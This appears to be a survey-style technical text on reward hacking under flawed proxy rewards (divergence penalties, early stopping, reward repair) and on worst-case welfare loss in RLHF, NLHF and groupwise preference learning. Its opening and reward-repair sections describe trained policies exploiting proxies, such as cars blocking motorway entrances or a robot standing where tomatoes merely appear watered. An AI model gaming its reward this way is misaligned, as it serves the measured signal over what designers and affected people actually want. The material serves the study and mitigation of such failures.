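The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* used proxies with known flaws. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked motorway entrances, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left other cars waiting. The pandemic proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions, and the proxy for controlling blood glucose prioritized cheap insulin treatment. For a chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one was the true objective.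 In a simple grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing where all the tomatoes appeared watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
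| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in every experiment. In the glucose experiment, penalising departure from the reference's occupancy instead of its action probabilities made a large difference. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general lower bound on true improvement. In the chatbot experiment, the two kinds of penalty are the same because each conversation has a single response.

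The evidence that chi-squared penalties work better than KL penalties is more mixed. The difference for the chatbot was small, and in the pandemic simulator the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on state occupancy. In the tomato world, the penalised policy did better than the policy trained on the true reward, which suggests that training on the true reward did not reach the optimum.

The researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. Designers who cannot observe the true reward cannot tune a penalty this way, so they may get worse results than the table shows.

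### The problem of knowing the correlation

The recommended penalty depends on the correlation r, which depends on the unobserved true reward. With g = 1 and χ² = 2, the guarantee is a gain of at least 0.2 when r = 0.8, but it allows a loss of up to 0.2 when r = 0.6. The guarantee becomes negative when r falls below 0.71.

People could estimate the correlation r by judging a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but the sample may miss rare errors. If the proxy is wrong only about action c and the sample does not include c, the estimate of r is exactly 1. This removes the penalty, and the policy that always takes c looks safe.

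Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to select r.

They report that their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method, while remaining competitive on the true reward. The earlier method estimates occupancy ratios by training a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference's. They also found that when this network was trained too little, policies visited states that the reference never reached. More training reduced such visits, but the proven error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so reducing the bound tenfold can take 10,000 times as much data.

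### Stopping early

Another way to limit departure is to stop optimising before the proxy reaches its maximum. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric rule for when to stop. They represent each policy as a point, its occupancy measure, and each reward function as the direction in which it increases fastest.

Suppose the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the next policy change makes an angle α with the proxy's direction, it makes an angle of at most α + θ with the true reward's direction, so it must increase the true reward as long as α + θ is below 90°. Training follows the steepest available increase in the proxy. The angle α is usually small early in training and grows as the limits of what is feasible force the policy to turn away from the proxy's direction. Training stops when α reaches 90°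 − θ.

The same geometry applies to the platform whose true utility weights four attributes equally while its proxy includes only two. The true and proxy directions are 45 degrees apart. When the system shifts attention towards the proxy's attributes, α is 8 degrees at the starting point and 45 degrees when all four attributes are equal. With θ = 45 degrees, the rule stops when the attributes are equal, where true utility peaks at 20. The rule stops too early if the designers set θ to 60 degrees and too late if they set it to 30, and true utility is 19.3 in both cases. Fully optimising the proxy gives a true utility of 14.1.

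In this example, an error of 15 degrees does little harm, but designers still need a bound on θ, which is as hard to obtain as the correlation. If the bound they choose is too small, the guarantee fails. The rule also assumes that training follows the steepest path through the space of occupancies, but gradient training of a neural network may not.

### Guarantees for a whole set of objectives

If designers know which features matter but not how much, they can seek a policy that does well for every possible weighting. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features might be speed, collisions and time spent in each lane. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals.

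If the weights form a vector of length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|J(expert) − J(learned)| ≤ distance between their feature totals.

Suppose an expert's totals for two features are 0.80 and 0.10, and the learner's are 0.83 and 0.14. The distance between these pairs is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, so the learner scores at most 0.05 below the expert under any allowed weights, whether or not it identifies the correct ones.

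Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the expert beats all previous policies by the largest margin, then trains a new policy for those weights. When the margin is small enough, a mixture of the trained policies nearly matches the expert's feature totals. The learner may still take quite different actions from the expert, because the algorithm selects policies by their features.

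Estimating the expert's totals can take a lot of data. With ten features between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.5 out of 10, their theorem gives a figure of about 48,000 recorded runs for 95% confidence. That many runs suffice even in the worst case, and many problems need far fewer.

The guarantee fails if an important feature is missing. A driver could match the expert's speed and lane use while failing to give way to pedestrians. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of their method that assumes the reward is linear in known features. This version had the best worst-case results when the assumed features were right, but its results worsened under rewards that included features absent from training.

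In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) replace the worst case over all weights with a high-confidence bound. They use the expert's demonstrations to compute a probability distribution over reward functions. They draw many reward functions from it, calculate the policy's loss under each, and report a high quantile of these losses. With 1,000 independent draws, one can be 95% confident that the 962nd smallest loss is an upper bound on the loss under 95% of the distribution.

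This is less conservative, because an implausible reward function has little influence on the result. But it does not limit how large the loss could be under the remaining 5%. It also depends on the prior probabilities assigned to reward functions and on a model of how the expert chooses actions. If the expert makes systematic mistakes that the model does not allow for, the distribution can concentrate on the wrong rewards, and the reported bound may be too low.

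### Repairing the proxy

All the methods so far try to limit the damage from the proxy's errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead uses human feedback to correct the proxy. It learns a correction to add to the designer's original reward function.

1. The algorithm trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It collects runs from this policy and from a reference policy.
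3. People compare pairs of runs, one from each policy, and say which they prefer.
4. The algorithm fits the correction to all comparisons so far, adds it to the original proxy and repeats.

Many corrections can fit the same comparison. If the proxy gives run A a total of 10 and run B a total of 6, but people prefer B, the algorithm could lower A's total or raise B's. The training loss favours lowering A's, because the method is designed for proxies that overrate bad behaviour. When the original proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the loss discourages changes to either run's total. Both effects weaken over successive rounds, so the algorithm can still learn the true reward even if the proxy's errors are of another kind.

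In the example with action c, the first trained policy always takes c. People prefer the reference's actions to c, so the correction lowers c's score. Randomly sampling the reference would take about 10,000 draws on average to produce c once, so using the trained policy to find errors can save much human effort. If thousands of actions are overrated, though, the correction must generalise from one to another, or the process needs a round for each.

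Searching for errors in the proxy is risky because it finds them by letting a policy exploit them. That may be acceptable in a simulator but not where a mistake is permanent. A divergence limit restricts such behaviour from the start, but it needs a reference policy that already performs well, whereas reward repair is meant to work with a poor one.

The paper proves a guarantee for a version of the algorithm that explores more widely. When the trained policy and the reference are too similar for a comparison to be informative, this version instead compares the two policies that differ most among those that might still be optimal. Its regret matches that of an earlier method for learning from preferences, up to constant factors. The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, where a run's true return is linear in known features. People's choices must also follow the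 Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one run depends on the difference between the two returns.

In simulated tests of reward hacking, the practical algorithm matched or beat methods that learn a reward from scratch or repair the proxy in other ways, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn good policies. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry model, so these tests do not show how well the method handles disagreement between people or systematic errors in their judgement.

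## Average user welfare learned from pairwise comparisons

A comparison between two answers shows which one a user prefers, but not by how much. When users disagree, comparisons may therefore fail to identify the answer that serves them best on average, even if the designers state average user welfare as the objective, every user reports their preferences sincerely and the data are unlimited.

### Distortion and the choice model

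Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss for one prompt with a finite list of possible answers. Each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and U(x) is the average utility of answer x over all users. For a policy that picks answers at random, U is the average over its picks. The distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all populations of users, of

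U(best permitted policy) / U(learned policy)

as the number of comparisons grows without limit. The permitted policies are either all policies or those within a chosen KL divergence of a reference policy.

Each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model. A user with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x with probability

σ(β · [u(x) − u(y)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

β measures how strongly a user's choice depends on the difference in value between two answers. With β = 5, a user who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, while a user who values them at 0.6 and 0.5 does so 62% of the time.

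The randomness in users' choices is useful because it carries some information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, weaker preferences produce more even votes. If users always picked the better answer, however small the difference, their choices would not show how strong their preferences were. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier results that distortion must then grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers.

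Comparisons give imperfect information about utility because the curve σ flattens as the utility difference grows. With β = 5, raising the difference from 0 to 0.2 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of choosing the better answer, but raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds only 1 point. Vote shares therefore undercount strong preferences. Repeated comparisons of the same pair by the same user would reveal that user's utility difference, but in this setting each user may provide only one comparison.

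### An upper bound from a tangent and a chord

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which doesn't use a reward model. It treats training as a game between two players who each choose a permitted policy. Each policy produces an answer, and a random user picks the one they prefer. NLHF returns an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent. Such a policy exists because the game is the same for both players and policies can randomise. For example, if users prefer a to b, b to c and c to a by equal margins, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

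The proof of its guarantee starts with a single user. Let d = u(x) − u(y). For d between 0 and 1, the curve σ(βd) lies below its tangent at 0, which has slope T = β/4. It lies above the chord that joins its points at d = 0 and d = 1, which has slope C = σ(β) − ½. For negative d, the curve is the mirror image and lies below the chord. Since T is at least C and utilities are never negative, both cases give

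σ(βd) − ½ ≤ T · u(x) − C · u(y).

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over users simply replaces u with U:

(share of users who prefer x to y) − ½ ≤ T · U(x) − C · U(y).

The inequality also holds on average when two policies pick x and y at random. Let the NLHF policy pick x and the best permitted policy pick y. NLHF wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left-hand side is at least 0. Hence C · U(best) ≤ T · U(NLHF), and the distortion is at most

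T/C = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Bound on distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The bound grows with β because sharper choices reveal less about how strong preferences are. Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6 as a plausible value and consider the resulting factor of 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case.

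The proof requires only that the set of policies permitted by the KL limit be closed and contain any mixture of two of its members, so the guarantee also holds with a chi-squared limit. If training uses a KL penalty instead, the bound compares the learned policy with every policy that is no further from the reference policy than it is. This comparison can be weak, since a method that always returned the reference policy would have a perfect ratio by the same measure.

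With finite data, the guarantee also weakens by an additive amount that depends on how often the rarest answer appears in comparisons. For ten equally common answers, β = 5 and a million users with one comparison each, this loss is about 0.008, ignoring constant factors. For a thousand answers, the loss exceeds 1, so the guarantee gives no information. A language model has far more possible answers, so in practice NLHF needs a preference model that generalises between similar answers, and the theorem does not cover that model's errors.

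### Why no method can guarantee a better ratio

Suppose β = 5 and there are two answers, A and B. In the first population, 19.9% of users value A at 1 and B at 0. The other 80.1% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for A, while the majority votes for B only 62% of the time because it only slightly prefers B, so each answer wins half of the comparisons.

A second population has A and B swapped, and its comparisons are also split evenly, so no amount of comparison data can show which population produced it. In the first population, A has an average utility of 0.199 and B has 0.080. A method that always picks B therefore has a ratio of 2.48 in the first population, and one that always picks A has the same ratio in the second.

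Choosing by coin toss lowers the ratio to 1.43 in both populations, but randomising helps less when there are more answers. Suppose the minority likes one of 100 answers, and the majority values each of the other 99 at 0.1. Every pair still splits the votes evenly, so every method picks the minority's answer at most 1% of the time in at least one arrangement of the answers. The ratio is then at least 2.45. As the number of answers grows and the majority's utility shrinks towards 0, the ratio approaches 2.53, which is the upper bound for NLHF. So no method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee a ratio below 2.53.

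Both average utilities approach 0 in that limit, so the largest ratio does not give the largest loss. If the majority values its answers at 0.35 instead of 0.1, and the size of the minority changes to keep the votes even, the two averages are 0.42 and 0.20. The ratio is only 2.0, but the loss rises from 0.12 to 0.21.

A second comparison from each user can provide new information. Suppose there are three answers, the majority's utility is 0.1, and every user compares A with B and A with C. If each user's two choices are independent given that user's utilities, A wins both comparisons for 31% of users when A is the special answer and for 25% when B is, a difference that a method could use. However, Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote, including NLHF and RLHF without a KL limit.

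### Why RLHF does worse in the worst case

RLHF gives each answer a single score, as if one typical user had made all the comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when users disagree, these scores rank answers by how often a random user prefers them to another answer drawn from the comparison data. Voting theorists call this frequency the Borda score. The result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each answer.

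At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its observed one, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted average rises with the score, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate.

RLHF's choice depends on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. A high Borda score guarantees success only against that sampled mixture. NLHF's policy is compared directly with the best permitted policy. For RLHF without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues apply the tangent-and-chord inequality twice, which gives an upper bound on distortion equal to the square of NLHF's. For β = 5, RLHF's distortion is between 3.48 and 6.42, compared with 2.53 for NLHF. When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice NLHF's.

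A KL limit can make matters much worse. Suppose β = 5 and users have these utilities:

| Users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Users prefer answer a to answer b in 71% of direct comparisons, but a beats answer c in 3.2% of comparisons and b beats c in 3.6%. If 99% of the sampled answers are c, and a and b are equally common among the rest, the comparisons with c largely determine the fit, and the reward model scores b above a.

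Without a KL limit this error is harmless, because the policy picks c. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c. With a KL limit of 1, the new policy can switch entirely to a or b but can hardly increase the probability of c. As c's probability in the reference approaches 0, RLHF moves to b, the best permitted policy moves to a, and the ratio approaches 0.194/0.030 = 6.5. A similar example with β = 10, a minority of 0.02% and a majority that values a at 0.1 gives a ratio of 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with β. NLHF keeps its factor of T/C because it uses the direct comparison between a and b.

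One answer can dominate the comparison data if it appears in many versions. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce paraphrases of the same answer, and that reward learning can be sensitive to the number of near-duplicates.

The worst result concerns how developers pair answers. Suppose β = 5 and three equal groups of users all value a first answer at 0.333. A second answer is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to the other two. Its average utility is lower, at 0.325, but users prefer it 50.9% of the time. Repeating this step means taking all utility from the best-off group and giving slightly less in total to the others. Each new answer narrowly beats the one before, while average utility falls towards 0.

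If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in this sequence, the reward model scores each answer higher than the one before it. RLHF then picks the final answer, and RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any fixed β. NLHF's bound still holds as long as users compare each pair at least some of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Gölz and colleagues also discuss Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. It fits the same kind of scores to users' votes and compares new and highly ranked models more often. Their theorem shows that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

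### A more favourable result for RLHF

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the reference policy gives. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the learned scores within a fixed range. Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one.

Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. In a regime of KL penalties that Oko and colleagues call representative, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible rate.

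The exponential example is consistent with this because it needs an extreme mismatch. Unless c is extraordinarily rare in the reference policy, RLHF can use its KL allowance to give c more often, which benefits most users. In their proof, Gölz and colleagues set c's probability below e^(−2e^β), or about 10^(−129) for β = 5, so B also grows exponentially with β.

The loss in the example is much smaller when the mismatch is less extreme. If the reference policy produces c one time in a billion and the KL limit is 1, RLHF raises the probability of c to about 6%. The best permitted policy then has only 1.4 times the average utility of RLHF's policy, instead of 6.5 times. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

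This makes the exponential result a much weaker argument against RLHF, but NLHF still has the stronger guarantee. Its factor is about β/2 for large β and does not depend on the mismatch. RLHF's lower bound of about β, which Gölz and colleagues proved without clipping, holds even when the distributions match, so for large β RLHF's worst case is still at least about twice NLHF's.

Matching the distributions also does not protect ordinary RLHF from badly chosen pairs. In the sequence of ever-worse answers, each answer appears in the comparisons about as often as the reference policy produces it, except the first and last, which appear half as often. Despite this small mismatch, the distortion is unbounded. Developers can avoid both problems by drawing the two answers in each comparison independently from the reference policy. Comparisons collected for another model, or chosen to pair similar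 answers, may not meet this condition.

### Guarantees for many groups of users

A policy with high average utility can serve some groups badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend NLHF to policies that know which groups a user belongs to. Their method achieves the same distortion bound as NLHF simultaneously for every group on a given list, even if the groups overlap.

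Training a separate policy for each group works only when the groups do not overlap. A user who is both over 60 and a coffee expert belongs to two groups but receives one answer. Training a policy for every combination of groups avoids this conflict, but 20 groups can have about a million combinations, with few users in most of them.

The new method, groupwise learning from human feedback, works as follows:

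1. It keeps one candidate policy and one weight for each group.
2. For each user, it mixes the candidates of that user's groups according to their weights.
3. The user compares one pair of answers. The method then updates the candidates and weights of all groups to which the user belongs.
4. The final policy picks one of the saved mixtures at random.

With high probability, no single permitted policy then beats the learned one by more than a small margin among the members of any group. The tangent-and-chord inequality converts this into a guarantee for each group with factor T/C, plus an error that shrinks as the data grow. The number of users needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users.

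The comparator for each group is the best policy that treats all members of the group alike, so a policy that uses more information about users can outperform it. Suppose half of all users value two answers at 1 and 0, and the other half value them at 0 and 1. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average welfare of 0.5, while a policy that gives each user their preferred answer has an average welfare of 1. The ratio between the two for the whole population is 0.5.

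The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. Apart from the error due to limited data, the loss is at most (T/C − 1) times the gap between the average welfare members would get if each received their own favourite answer and the average they would get from the group's best permitted policy. If these averages are 0.82 and 0.80 and β = 5, the loss is at most 1.53 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03. This limits the ratio to 1.04 instead of 2.53.

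Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and they used other people's ratings to measure utility. They considered the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second experiment, a language model playing 16 personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the highest distortion in any group, averaged over runs.

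| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise method with only one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee experiment, giving everyone a random coffee served the worst-off group better than NLHF did. NLHF raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The groupwise method avoided this harm, though it improved only slightly on random choice.

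These figures are ratios measured on particular data, so they do not test the worst case. In the main experiments, simulated users always chose the option they rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β and makes the bound infinite. With β = 4, the coffee results were similar, at 1.09 for the groupwise method and 1.27 for NLHF. Even at this β, the theorem's error term for about 3,000 users is too large to guarantee anything for a group containing half of them. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data, so other groups might show a smaller difference.

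### What the guarantees assume

The ratio depends on where zero lies on each user's utility scale, but comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so no amount of comparison data can locate that zero. The upper limit of 1 also matters, because it puts all users on a common scale. If some users care ten times as much about the answers as others, the average is meaningful only if their utilities reflect this.

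The shared β makes it possible to compare strength of preference between users. A person with β = 10 and a utility difference of 0.1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, as does a person with β = 1 and a difference of 1. Without a shared β, someone who answers carefully about things that hardly matter would count as having strong preferences. If β varies between users, the proof still works with the largest β in T and the smallest in C. For values between 1 and 5, the factor rises to 1.25/0.231 = 5.4, compared with 2.53 when everyone has β = 5.

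The people who make the comparisons must also be a random sample of the users. If paid raters differ from the users, the theorem bounds the average utility of people like the raters.

The restriction to a single prompt is less serious for the ratio itself, because a policy that achieves the factor T/C on every prompt also achieves it on average over prompts. But achieving it on every prompt requires enough information about users' preferences on each one, and most prompts in use will never have appeared in the comparison data.

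Average utility is a contestable goal even with perfect information. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it with a theorem that derives it from widely accepted axioms. The paper acknowledges that the theorem concerns preferences between gambles, while its own utilities concern fixed outcomes. A utility that explains how consistently someone chooses between two answers does not necessarily describe which risks that person would accept.

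In the lower-bound example, answer A is worth 1 to a fifth of users and nothing to everyone else, while answer B gives four-fifths of users a small benefit. A has the higher average utility, so choosing B is a failure under the distortion measure, but someone who cares more about how many people benefit could reasonably prefer B. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, though someone with a strict view of fairness could dispute even that it is necessary.
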